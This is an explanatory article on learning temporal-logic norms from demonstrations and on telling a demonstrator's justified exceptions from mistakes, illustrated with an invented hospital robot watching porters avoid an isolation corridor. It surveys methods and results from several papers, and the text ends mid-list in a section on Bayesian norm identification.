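# Telling justified exceptions from mistakes when learning rules from behaviour

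## What a broken rule can mean to a learner

Learning rules from demonstrations is a family of methods in artificial intelligence and robotics. A system watches a person or another machine, called the demonstrator, and infers the rules behind the behaviour instead of receiving them from a programmer. These rules are norms, or statements of what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in given circumstances.

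People who know how a system should behave often cannot write it down in a formal language. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes writing formal specifications as error-prone, particularly for non-experts. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* that incorrect behaviour can be catastrophic in autonomous vehicles and medical devices. Watching people who already do the job well seems to offer a way to avoid writing the specification by hand.

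People who do a job well also break rules. For a learner, a violation is behaviour that conflicts with a rule as the learner currently states it, so the fault may lie in the statement. In the basic method of *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), a single violation permanently removes an obligation from the list of candidates. Only an extended version relaxes this, by using a threshold. *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group* (2025), a study of how people walk around groups of pedestrians, instead assumes that people generally respect social norms, and that a violation is either an honest mistake or has an explanation in details the observer cannot see. The difference between the two may not matter much if the aim is only to detect the norm, but it matters a great deal for a robot, which should never copy a mistake but should sometimes copy a justified exception.

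### Porters, a corridor and a little temporal logic

In an invented case, a hospital's new delivery robot spends its first weeks only watching human porters carry samples and equipment between wards. Two routes connect the wards, and one of them runs through the isolation corridor. Porters mostly take the other route, so the robot considers the rule "always avoid the isolation corridor". Then it sees a porter walk through the corridor.

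Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and many rule learners use it. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step of a trip. Three will do here: *c*, the porter is in the isolation corridor; *e*, there is an emergency; *l*, the porter makes a record in the corridor log. The ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) combine propositions within a step, and four operators reach across steps:

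- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

A trip satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trip's first step. Because recorded trips end, learners often use a version of the logic for finite sequences, or traces. F *l* then means that the porter makes the record before the recording stops, so a porter who fills in the log at the end of the shift, after the recording has stopped, looks the same as one who never fills it in.

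With this much notation, the robot can write down four readings of what it saw.

| Reading | Formula | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, plus errors | G ¬*c*, broken at some error rate | Entries scattered over trips of all kinds |
| The rule, with an exception | G (*c* → *e*) | Entries clustered on emergencies |
| The rule, plus a duty to log | G ¬*c*; failing that, G (*c* → F *l*) | Entries followed by a log record |
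| No such rule | true | No effort to avoid the corridor |

If the entry was **noise**, it is not evidence against the rule. Noise covers a porter's slip, bad luck such as a locked door on the other route, and faulty recording. Because of bad luck, a porter can set out to comply on every trip and still end up in the corridor on some of them. This is the reason to track the compliance rate, the probability that a demonstrator sets out to follow the rule on a given occasion.

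Recording errors need separate treatment. According to Fahim and colleagues, earlier learners mostly allowed for wrong labels on traces but assumed the traces themselves were accurate. Their method considers every trace within a fixed number of flipped propositions of the recorded one, and requires at least one of them to fit the formula. If one flip is allowed, a trip recorded with the porter in the corridor for a single step can count as a clean trip. This allows for a faulty badge reader, but it would also accept a brief entry in a real emergency, so the robot would never learn that emergencies are an exception.

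**An exception.** On this reading the rule is defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but gives way when a recognised exception applies. The emergency is a justified exception, so breaking the rule during it is not wrong. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, writes such rules by adding the negation of the exception to the rule's condition. In the paper's example, a fictional privacy act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, so "never collect" becomes "if there is no court order, never collect". The porters' version, checked at every step, is G (¬*e* → ¬*c*), which is equivalent to G (*c* → *e*): whenever a porter is in the corridor, there is an emergency.

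Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls a norm in this state "defeated", meaning that the porter does not comply with it but does not violate it either. Alcaraz also mentions a rival view, in which the porter who enters in an emergency has done the second-best thing and has still committed one violation.

Defeasible rules have a long history outside computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* starts that history with Aristotle and generalisations that hold "for the most part". In 1930 David Ross described prima facie obligations, which give good but defeasible grounds for thinking one ought to act on them. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that some circumstances defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the facts meet the standard definition of one. The epistemologist John Pollock later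 distinguished two ways of defeating an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. For the porters, a cardiac arrest at the far end of the corridor rebuts the case for staying out, and a notice that the last infectious patient went home yesterday undercuts it.

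Nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many exceptions to laws of nature have never come up, and some may be beyond what anyone can imagine. The same is true of hospital rules. G (*c* → *e*) has no clause for a burst pipe on the other route, so a robot that takes the formula as complete will misread the behaviour of the first porter who finds one.

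**A duty to log.** The rule might also come with a back-up duty to log any entry. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises only because someone has violated another duty. The obvious formula, G ¬*c* ∧ G (*c* → F *l*), fails because it is logically equivalent to G ¬*c* alone. A trip without an entry satisfies the logging clause automatically, and a trip with an entry has already violated G ¬*c*. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, a reply to Governatori, sort runs into classes instead. If we simplify their scheme for the porters and ignore emergencies, every possible trip falls into exactly one of three classes: G ¬*c* for full compliance, F *c* ∧ G (*c* → F *l*) for trips with an entry where every entry is eventually followed by a record, and F (*c* ∧ ¬F *l*) for trips with an entry that the porter never logs. They note that a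 real norm would set a time limit where their formula has "eventually".

**No rule.** The last formula, "true", permits every trip. Porters go whichever way suits them, and the robot has mistaken a habit or the building's layout for a norm.

### Counting the trips

Suppose the robot has watched 100 trips, 10 of them during emergencies. Porters entered the corridor on all 10 emergency trips and on 2 others. To compare the readings, the robot computes the probability of this exact record under each one. These probabilities are tiny, so their logarithms are easier to work with. The reading with the log-likelihood nearest to zero fits the record best.

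- Noise, with a 12% chance of entry on every trip: 12 ln 0.12 + 88 ln 0.88 ≈ −36.7.
- An emergency exception, with entry rates of 95% in emergencies and 2% otherwise: 10 ln 0.95 + 2 ln 0.02 + 88 ln 0.98 ≈ −10.1.
- No rule, with two equally attractive routes: 100 ln 0.5 ≈ −69.3.

The log-likelihood of the exception reading is about 26.6 higher than that of noise, which makes the record some 350 billion times more probable. That figure slightly overstates the lead. The exception reading has two adjustable rates where noise has one, and a standard correction for the extra rate (half the logarithm of the number of trips) takes off about 2.3. The sum also treats the trips as independent. If one porter made all ten emergency runs, the robot has learned more about that porter than about the hospital. Even so, the lead is large enough that a good deal of correction would not remove it.

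The figure for "no rule" is softer than it looks, because it rests entirely on the assumption about the two routes. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, build this dependence into their method. Their score for a rule needs only two numbers: how often the demonstrator satisfies the rule, and how often someone choosing actions at random would satisfy it. The gain over random behaviour is the number of demonstrations times the information gain (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the two rates. For the porters that is

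100 × [0.88 ln (0.88/0.5) + 0.12 ln (0.12/0.5)] ≈ 32.6,

exactly the gap between −36.7 and −69.3. Now change the building. If the isolation corridor is a tiresome detour that porters with no rule to follow would take on 12% of trips anyway, the gap shrinks to nothing, and noise ties with no rule at all. If it is a shortcut that such porters would take nine times out of ten, the no-rule figure drops to about −204. Avoidance is evidence of a norm only to the extent that the demonstrators had some reason to go in. *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group* relies on the same idea in words: it infers a social norm from what people do most of the time when they pass up an alternative that might even have served them better.

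Counting entries can't separate the logging reading from the noise reading, because both include the rule "stay out" and they differ only in what happens after an entry. The robot has to look at the log. Suppose porters log 11 of the 12 entries, and that porters log 90% of entries if they have a duty to and 10% if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 9 to the power 10, or about 3.5 billion to one in favour of the duty. Which entries the porters log also matters. Governatori distinguishes duties that compensate for a violation from duties that follow an act whether or not it was a violation. The privacy act's duty to destroy information is of the first kind, since it doesn't apply to information collected lawfully. If porters logged their 2 ordinary entries and none of the 10 emergency ones, that would suggest they think an emergency entry needs no compensation.

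A hundred trips provide plenty of evidence. A smaller record might have only 10 trips, with a single entry, made in the only emergency. The probability of this record is 0.95 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.79 under the exception and 0.12 × 0.88⁹ ≈ 0.038 under noise at a 12% rate. The evidence favours the exception by about 21 to 1, which seems strong.

Evidence of 21 to 1 for an emergency exception is not enough once the robot considers how it came to suspect emergencies. The trip also took place on a particular day of the week, on a particular person's shift and with a particular load on the trolley. Suppose that 50 circumstances could each have been the exception, and that before watching anyone the robot gave each a fiftieth of the probability it gave to noise. The odds of the emergency exception against noise are then 21 × 1/50, or about 0.42 to 1, which gives the exception a probability of just under 30%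 if those are the only two readings considered. Noise remains more likely even if it is given the same 2% background rate that the exception reading has for ordinary trips, because the evidence for the exception is then 47.5 to 1, and it would take 50 to 1 to make the two equally likely.

If a porter goes through the corridor in one more emergency, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95/0.12, to about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. With the full 100 trips, the penalty for having 50 suspects hardly matters, because 350 billion divided by 50 is still 7 billion.

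In an intermediate case, five of the 50 circumstances were present on the entry trip and on no other. Each gets the same 21 to 1, and together they are favoured over noise by about 2.1 to 1. The robot should then treat an exception as more likely than a mistake, though it cannot tell which of the five circumstances explains it.

### Too strict and too loose

A learned rule can be too strict, forbidding behaviour that the true rule allows, or too loose, allowing behaviour that the true rule forbids. If emergencies are an exception, a robot that has learned G ¬*c* is too strict and will take the long way round with a defibrillator. If they are not, a robot that has learned G (*c* → *e*) is too loose and will carry an infection from ward to ward.

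Design choices unrelated to hospitals, such as a preference for short formulas, affect whether a learner treats a broken rule as an exception or a mistake. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard version of the problem, in which the learner looks for a formula that keeps the share of misclassified examples within a set tolerance. Learners of this type usually choose the smallest such formula. Suppose a supervisor adds 100 trips through the corridor in ordinary circumstances and marks them all as unacceptable. G ¬*c* now misclassifies 12 of the 200 trips, or 6%, and G (*c* → *e*) misclassifies 2, or 1%. At a tolerance of 10%, both formulas pass, so the learner chooses the shorter one and counts the exceptions as errors. At 2%, G ¬*c* fails and the learner has to find the emergency clause. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore largely decides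 whether the learner finds the exception, though they were probably thinking about label quality.

Computing time also favours smaller formulas. On data from a pushing robot, Gaglione and colleagues found a formula of size 2 with an error of 19.33% in 37 seconds. Finding a formula of size 3 took 38 minutes and reduced the error to 15.67%.

Without the supervisor's negative examples, a learner may settle on a rule that is too loose. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that negative examples are often unavailable, because collecting them may mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. The shortest formula that fits a set of acceptable trips is "true", which permits everything, while the strictest model accepts only the recorded trips. To avoid both extremes, Roy and colleagues cap the size of the formula and,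 under the cap, look for one such that no other candidate accepts a strictly smaller subset of its traces. They do not claim that this recovers the true rule, since E. M. Gold showed in 1967 that exact identification from positive examples is impossible for model classes like these. Their method also has to accept every example it receives. If it were given all 100 porter trips as acceptable, it could return neither G ¬*c* nor G (*c* → *e*), because the 2 stray entries violate both, and it would have to loosen the rule to allow those mistakes.

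Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method does tolerate slips, and it favours strict rules. When two rules fit the same demonstrations and one permits everything the other does and more, the method always chooses the stricter one, because the wider rule is easier to satisfy by accident. They tested it in a small grid world where a robot had already been given the goals of reaching a recharging tile and avoiding lava. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules, the method recovered exactly the extra rule the demonstrator had in mind, which was not to recharge while wet. But the same preference rules out exceptions that nobody has had occasion to use. The hospital robot would choose "emergencies only" over "emergencies or fire drills" for as long as no fire drill took place, whatever the hospital's actual policy.

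Since neither error is avoidable altogether, the robot needs a way of acting on an exception that it only suspects. Let *p* be the probability that the exception is valid, *L* the harm of breaking a valid rule, and *S* the harm of refusing a valid exception. If the robot enters the corridor, it does harm *L* in the cases where the rule still binds, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it stays out, the expected harm is *pS*. Entering is better when *pS* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

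*p* > *L*/(*L* + *S*).

Medical statisticians use the same rule in decision curve analysis, a way of judging whether a predictive test is worth acting on. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as bad for him as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* does the reverse calculation, deriving a threshold of 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 from a harm ratio of 4.

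The right action for the robot can differ from the one the best-supported rule prescribes. After ten trips, the emergency exception had a probability of just under 30%. If arriving late is four times as bad as a needless walk through the corridor, the threshold is 0.2 and the robot should go in, even though the exception probably does not exist. If the infection risk is instead four times as bad as arriving late, the threshold is 0.8 and the robot should stay out, even after the second emergency has raised the probability to 77%. A single threshold for the whole hospital would be a mistake, because *S* is large for a defibrillator and close to zero for clean linen.

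*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold differently. It uses language models to simulate road users, and it describes two kinds of failure, obeying a traffic rule in a real emergency and breaking one for convenience. Each agent scores the legitimacy of a violation from 1 to 100, based on whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is minimal, and whether a compliant alternative would achieve the same thing. The agent must comply if the score falls below a threshold set by its personality, which is higher for cautious characters. This suits a simulation meant to produce believable people, since people do differ in this way. But in a hospital, it seems wrong for two robots that agree on the facts and the harms to disagree about the corridor because one is timid.

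### When the trips cannot settle it

The result of the calculation with 100 trips depended mostly on the assumption that noise had the same 12% rate on every trip, which made entries that clustered on emergencies count against noise. The rate of real mistakes often varies with the situation. Suppose some porters know that the rule has no exception for emergencies, but panic in emergencies and take the shorter way. Their entry rates are 95% in emergencies and 2% on other trips, and the log-likelihood is −10.1, the same as for a genuine exception, so watching another thousand trips would not separate the two explanations.

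Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They describe a person by a reward function, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour regardless of the reward. More data cannot help, because this holds even if the observer knows how the person would act in every situation.

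Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and happens to act this way. Every sensible pair also has a mirror image of about the same complexity, with the opposite wishes and the opposite way of pursuing them. Porters who want to contain infection and are fairly good at it behave exactly like porters who want to spread it and are reliably bad at it. We reject the second description because of what we already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and say that a learner must build them in because it cannot deduce them from observation. One such assumption is that errors fall at random, which is reasonable for locked doors but not for panic.

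People nearby may provide some of the information missing from the porters' movements. Some violations are followed by a sanction, an observable reaction of disapproval or punishment. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested how 200 people in the United States use such reactions. Participants read about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops paper in the street, then judged how likely it was that a norm existed. Seeing the act lowered their belief in a norm, and supposing that a bystander had objected raised it again.

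In the littering story, the model that best matched their judgements (a correlation of 0.934) let the norm influence both what people want and what they do. A model with norms but no desires did much worse, at 0.461. The results for the tray story were less clear, because two simpler models, each leaving out one of those influences, fitted slightly better than the full one.

If a ward sister scolds porters after ordinary entries but says nothing after emergency ones, the hospital robot has evidence that the emergency entries are a justified exception and not the result of panic. This evidence is imperfect because Tan and Ong give the bystander desires too, and a sister who hates noise in the corridor would scold people even if there were no rule. She may also stay silent only because she is making allowances for frightened colleagues.

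The robot could also ask a teacher. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, the teacher cannot write temporal logic but can label individual traces as acceptable or not. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it. A single label on an emergency trip would show whether the porters were panicking or justified, provided the teacher judges what the rule allows and doesn't answer the easier question of what porters usually do.

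## A demonstrator who tries and fails: temporal-logic rules in two small worlds

A porter who tries to avoid the corridor but finds the other door locked takes the same path as one who never cared about avoiding it. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, built an early learner that can consider what the demonstrator was trying to do, not just the path taken. They tested it in two simulated worlds where the demonstrator breaks the rule on most steps.

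Both worlds are Markov decision processes. The demonstrator is in one of a finite number of states, chooses an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The learner knows these probabilities. It receives recordings of states and actions and searches for an LTL formula that explains them. The usual alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a numerical reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz preferred formulas because human instructors can find a reward function hard to understand and correct, and some moral and social goals have a time structure that rewards may not capture.

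### The cost of a violation

A formula holds or fails, so a porter who takes one step into the corridor and a porter who spends the whole shift there both simply fail G ¬*c*. To tell them apart, Kasenberg and Scheutz define a violation cost. It is the smallest discounted number of time steps that the learner must delete from a trajectory so that the rest satisfies the formula:

Viol(φ, τ) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the deleted steps *t*,

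where the minimum runs over all sets of deletions that leave a trajectory satisfying φ, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a porter is in the corridor only at steps 2 and 4 of a trip, with an emergency at step 4 and γ = 0.9. To satisfy G ¬*c*, the learner has to delete both steps, for a penalty of 0.9² + 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.47. To satisfy G (*c* → *e*), it deletes only step 2, for a penalty of 0.81. The formula "true" has a penalty of 0. A formula that no behaviour can satisfy has the maximum penalty, 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the same as deleting every step forever. Discounting keeps these infinite sums finite, but it also gives the same entry a penalty of 1 at the start of a trip and 0.35 ten steps later, which is hard to justify for infections.

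Because these formulas describe behaviour that goes on forever, the learner assumes that the demonstrator acts at random after the recording ends. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this is probably false, but it avoids crediting the demonstrator with compliance that nobody saw.

The formula "true" always has the lowest violation cost, so the learner scores each formula by subtracting the cost that purely random behaviour would incur. A more negative score is better, and "true" scores zero. The learner also counts the symbols in each formula and keeps the formulas that no other formula beats on both score and length (the Pareto-efficient ones). The system's designer chooses which of these to use. The learner searches by genetic programming, which creates new formulas by recombining and mutating old ones. Each version of the score had 20 runs, each with a population of 100 over 50 generations,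 and the runs considered only formulas beginning with G.

### SlimChance

The smaller world has two states, good and bad, and two actions, trying and not trying. Trying leads to the good state 1% of the time, and not trying always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator's rule is G *good*. In three recordings of ten steps each, the demonstrator tried at every step and reached the good state once.

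The state-based version of the score uses only the states visited, which carry very little information here. Ten tries in a row all fail about 90% of the time, and ten random choices between the two actions produce no success about 95% of the time. In 18 of the 20 runs, the search returned only G ⊥ ("always false"), which no behaviour can satisfy, and in the other two it returned the true rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz report the same length and the same score, −0.314, for both formulas, so the search could not rank one above the other. They note the exact tie but don't explain it. It is odd because, on the definition above, the demonstrator and a random agent should violate an unsatisfiable formula to the same maximum degree, giving it a score of zero.

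The action-based version asks what the demonstrator could expect from the chosen actions. It has four steps:

1. Replay the recording alongside an automaton that keeps track of the formula, choosing the deletions that make the violation cost lowest.
2. Note which actions the demonstrator took in each combination of world state and automaton state.
3. Build a policy that picks at random among those actions, and among all available actions where the recording is silent.
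4. Compute the expected violation cost of that policy from the known probabilities, and subtract the expected cost of acting at random throughout.

In SlimChance the resulting policy is "always try". It reaches the good state on 1% of steps, compared with 0.5% for a random agent, and this small difference no longer depends on whether the demonstrator was lucky during the recording. The search returned G *good* in all 20 runs. The demonstrator's actions were strong evidence, since an agent tossing a coin would try 30 times in a row in about one in a billion recordings.

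Five runs also returned G (*good* ∨ X *good*), which requires only that each step be good or come just before a good one. This rule is too loose, but its score of −0.94 is about twice as good as the −0.46 of the true rule, G *good*. Under the looser rule, each success also makes the bad step before it acceptable, so it saves two deletions instead of one. The true rule remains a candidate only because it has two symbols and the looser one has five, so a designer who cared more about fit than brevity would pick the wrong rule.

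Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, learn formulas about the probability of a temporal pattern from whole stochastic models labelled positive or negative. Under such a rule, a SlimChance demonstrator who always tries could count as fully compliant. However, the learner would need a model of the demonstrator's policy, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz need only three short recordings.

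### CleaningWorld

Looking at the demonstrator's actions separates bad luck from indifference, but it can't help in the same way when the demonstrator breaks the rule on purpose. In the larger world, a vacuum-cleaning robot starts with five units of dirt and three units of battery. Each vacuuming step removes one unit of dirt and uses one unit of battery. The rule is G ((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), or "keep vacuuming until the room is clean".

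The robot cannot obey the rule throughout. Three units of battery are not enough to remove five units of dirt, and if the battery dies the robot can never act again, so every later step would be a violation. The demonstrator was minimising violation cost, so it vacuumed twice, docked, waited, undocked, vacuumed twice more, and then docked, waited and undocked again. Six of its ten actions broke the rule. When the recording stopped, the battery was full and one unit of dirt remained. Nothing in this world is random, so the three recordings were identical and the second and third added no information.

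| Formula | Symbols | Recorded states to delete | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs returning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), the true rule | 5 | 6 of 11 | −215.79 | −75.11 | none |
| G *roomClean* | 2 | 11 of 11 | −208.70 | −72.74 | all 40 |
| G F *roomClean* | 3 | 0 of 11 | −216.91 | −75.16 | all 40 |

The search found the true rule but discarded it. G F *roomClean* is shorter and scores slightly better on both versions, so a longer search would not have selected the true rule either.

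The search returned two rules, and neither matches the true one. G *roomClean* is too strict because it forbids every dirty moment, including those the robot spends vacuuming. The room was dirty in all 11 recorded states, so nothing in the recorded behaviour counts in this formula's favour. All of its advantage over random behaviour comes from the assumed future, in which even a random agent has a fair chance of removing the last unit of dirt. G F *roomClean* is too loose because it requires only that the room always becomes clean at some later point. A robot could idle on its dock for a week before cleaning and still satisfy it.

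With G F *roomClean*, the learner did in a sense absorb an exception into a looser rule, because the charging stops no longer violate anything. But it dropped the duty to keep vacuuming, so every other kind of pause is now acceptable too, which would not be true of a rule like "keep vacuuming, except to recharge". Two action-based runs returned a formula that looks more like an exception, G ((F *roomClean*) ∨ *dock*), which explicitly exempts docking. The exemption improves the score only in the third decimal place, since the looser rule already allowed docking.

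Kasenberg and Scheutz, by contrast, argue that the simple formulas, especially G *roomClean*, arguably describe the behaviour better than the true rule, because they are shorter and generate identical trajectories. For G *roomClean* this seems right as long as the robot stays in this world. A robot penalised for every step the room is dirty will vacuum as fast as its battery allows, as the demonstrator did. The argument is weaker for G F *roomClean*, because a robot following it has no reason to hurry. And G *roomClean* matches the true rule only while vacuuming is the only way to remove dirt. Given a mop that works twice as fast, a robot following G *roomClean* would use it, while one following the true rule would keep vacuuming. This difference matters because Kasenberg and Scheutz want people to apply the learned rules to new problems.

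They acknowledge that a simple reward for the good state or the clean room would describe both worlds, and they expect inverse reinforcement learning would find it faster. Their method took about three minutes per run on SlimChance with the state-based score and six with the action-based one. On CleaningWorld, which has only 77 states and five actions, it took about 5 hours 20 minutes and 9 hours 9 minutes, respectively. The time for one round of the cost calculation grows with the square of the number of states, and they say much larger problems are certainly out of reach.

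The method also requires an accurate model of how the world works. If the learner's model of SlimChance wrongly showed that trying made no difference, a demonstrator who always tried would look no better than a random one, and G *good* would score zero. A hospital robot would likewise need data on how often the door on the other route is locked before it could treat an entry as bad luck.

### Learning from a slip

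Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, whose two-number score the porters' robot borrowed earlier, criticised the long run times and avoided them by not planning separately for each candidate rule. Their search through 930 candidates took about 95 seconds. They had to calculate how often random behaviour would satisfy a rule for only 172 of them, because they could use knowledge of which rules imply which others to skip the rest. The score tolerates slips, but it would rate a rule and its opposite equally, so they also assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. Armstrong and Mindermann say every learner needs a normative assumption of this kind.

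A score that tolerates some failures can still miss a rule that the demonstrator tried and failed to follow. In SlimChance, none of the three recordings satisfies G *good*, so this score would give the true rule no support.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, traced the weakness to the model of the demonstrator. The older model predicts actions as if the demonstrator knew in advance where it would slip, while the new one lets each choice depend only on what has happened so far. They compared the two on a single failed demonstration in a grid. The agent tries to reach a yellow tile and avoid red ones, but wind sometimes blows it off course. The new model rated the true rule more than three times as likely as either half alone or no rule. The older model ranked the true rule below all three alternatives.

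In a second test they gave the new model six demonstrations without saying that one had failed. An agent that steps in water must dry off before recharging, and in the failed run the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to do so. Under the model, the full rule was still about 160,000 times more likely than the next most likely of the eight candidates.

A slip can help reveal a rule by putting the agent in a situation that a flawless demonstration might not show. In the main example in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), wind pushes an agent into water, and the agent then detours to a drying tile before heading for the charger. The detour is surprising unless some rule forbids recharging while wet, and an agent that had stayed dry would have given no evidence of that rule. The algorithm finds such surprising choices and guesses whether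 a path the agent could have taken instead would have been acceptable, for example that going straight to the charger would not have been. It then looks for a small automaton consistent with its guesses, and repeats. With the rules about lava and recharging already given, this took about six minutes from one unfinished demonstration.

They also state that if two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in an environment, as happened in CleaningWorld, demonstrations from that environment cannot distinguish the tasks without strong prior beliefs or other information.

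Some learning methods avoid having to tell exceptions from mistakes by assuming that demonstrators never fail. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, allow demonstrators to be inefficient but require every demonstration to satisfy the rule. This makes sense when a person is guiding a robot arm through making a drink, and it means nobody has to demonstrate a spill as a negative example. For the porters, this requirement would rule out G ¬*c* after the first entry, whatever the reason for that entry.

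### Correcting the record

All of these methods rely on the recording being correct, while Fahim and colleagues allow for flipped entries. They measure the flips by Hamming distance, the number of true-or-false entries that differ between two traces of equal length, and group together all traces within distance *k* of the recorded one.

These groups grow quickly as *k* increases. A 20-step trip with three propositions has 60 entries, so its group contains 61 traces for *k* = 1, 1,831 for *k* = 2 and more than half a million for *k* = 4.

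Each trace in a group has a switch. If the solver turns the switch on, that trace must satisfy the formula if the example was positive and violate it if the example was negative. A group with every switch off counts as an error. The solver looks for the shortest formula that keeps the share of such groups within a tolerance. The user can also require particular propositions to appear in the formula.

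The results are modest. One test used an air-conditioning system with the rule G ((*hot* ∧ *occupied*) → X *AC*), meaning that if a room is hot and occupied, the cooling is on at the next step. In three of four trials the method returned G (*AC* → *occupied*), which forbids cooling an empty room, though the true rule allows it, and allows a hot, occupied room to go uncooled, though the true rule forbids it. The trials took between 6.5 and 73 seconds, while an older method given the same user hints took less than 2.5 seconds.

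In six further tests on standard patterns, the method learned ¬*x*₀ instead of G ¬*x*₀, so the ban covers only the first step, and it dropped the inner "always" from G (*x*₁ → G *x*₀). None of the ten learned formulas matches the true one. Fahim and colleagues call the results preliminary and argue that their formulas tend to be closer to the true ones than the older method's, which seems fair for several of the ten.

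The more serious problem for telling exceptions from mistakes is the one the porters' robot had when it allowed for a faulty badge reader. A single flip turns a brief emergency entry into a trip that never entered the corridor. If porters spend one step in the corridor on each of ten emergency trips and *k* = 1, G ¬*c* makes no errors, and the learner returns it because it is shorter than G (*c* → *e*).

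More data would not help, because the learner judges each correction separately and applies no penalty for it. It would correct away a thousand emergency entries as easily as ten. By contrast, exceptions exceed a misclassification tolerance once they become common enough, and violation cost rises with every entry. Here only the length of a visit keeps it from being corrected away, since a single correction cannot remove a visit in which the porter spends two steps in the corridor.

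The learner would recover the exception if it lowered an explanation's probability for each correction the explanation needs. If the badge reader gets 1% of its entries wrong, each correction makes the record 99 times less likely. Ten corrections make it about 10²⁰ times less likely, which far outweighs the 50-fold penalty for picking one of 50 possible exceptions. Ten reader errors that all happened to fall in emergencies would be a remarkable coincidence, but a learner that never adds up its corrections can't take that into account.

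Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, deliberately alter every demonstration that violates a specification someone has already written, moving the path as little as possible to make it comply. A robot then learns with extra reward for staying near the repaired paths. In their navigation tasks, where violations are errors, the trained agents matched or beat agents trained on expert-designed rewards and hit obstacles far less often. With the porters' trips and the rule G ¬*c*, the same procedure would reroute every emergency run around the corridor, and the robot would get extra reward for staying near routes that no porter took.

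## Inferring norms in groups where violations are common

A learner that watches a whole group sees more behaviour than one that watches a single demonstrator, but some of that behaviour comes from members who don't care about the norm. The learner also sees how the rest of the group reacts, which is further evidence about the norm.

Counting is the simplest way to handle frequent violations. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi assume that all agents share a library of plans, which the learner knows. When an agent acts, the learner works out which plan it is following and lists the other plans with the same starting point and goal. Anything the agent did along the way may be obligatory and can't be prohibited, while actions that appear only in the other plans may be prohibited.

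The extended version keeps two counts for each candidate norm, whereas the basic version drops a candidate after one violation. For a prohibition, the first count is the number of times an agent passes up a plan that would have broken it, and the second is the number of times an agent breaks it. The learner keeps the norm if the first count divided by the second exceeds a threshold. Over the porters' 100 trips, the counts are 88 and 12, a ratio of about 7.3, so the learner keeps the norm with a threshold of 5 and drops it with a threshold of 10.

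Because these norms apply within a task, the learner could find the exception with the higher threshold. If the library lists emergency runs as a separate task, the ratio is 44 for ordinary deliveries and zero for emergencies, and a threshold of 10 leaves a ban that covers only ordinary deliveries. But someone must already have put that distinction into the library. With a threshold of 5, the learner also keeps the general ban, which is too strict.

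Worse, the ratio can pass both thresholds even when there is no norm. If the corridor is one of 20 equally good routes, porters who choose at random will avoid it 19 times for every entry, which gives a ratio of 19.

### Odds against "no norms"

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, replaced the ratio with probabilities. They model a society as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions, and each agent travels from a start node to a destination. A norm can restrict the path in six ways, which come in pairs:

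- The path must include node *n*, or must never include it.
- Straight after node *m*, the path must go to *n*, or must not go there.
- At some point after node *m*, the path must reach *n*, or must never reach it.

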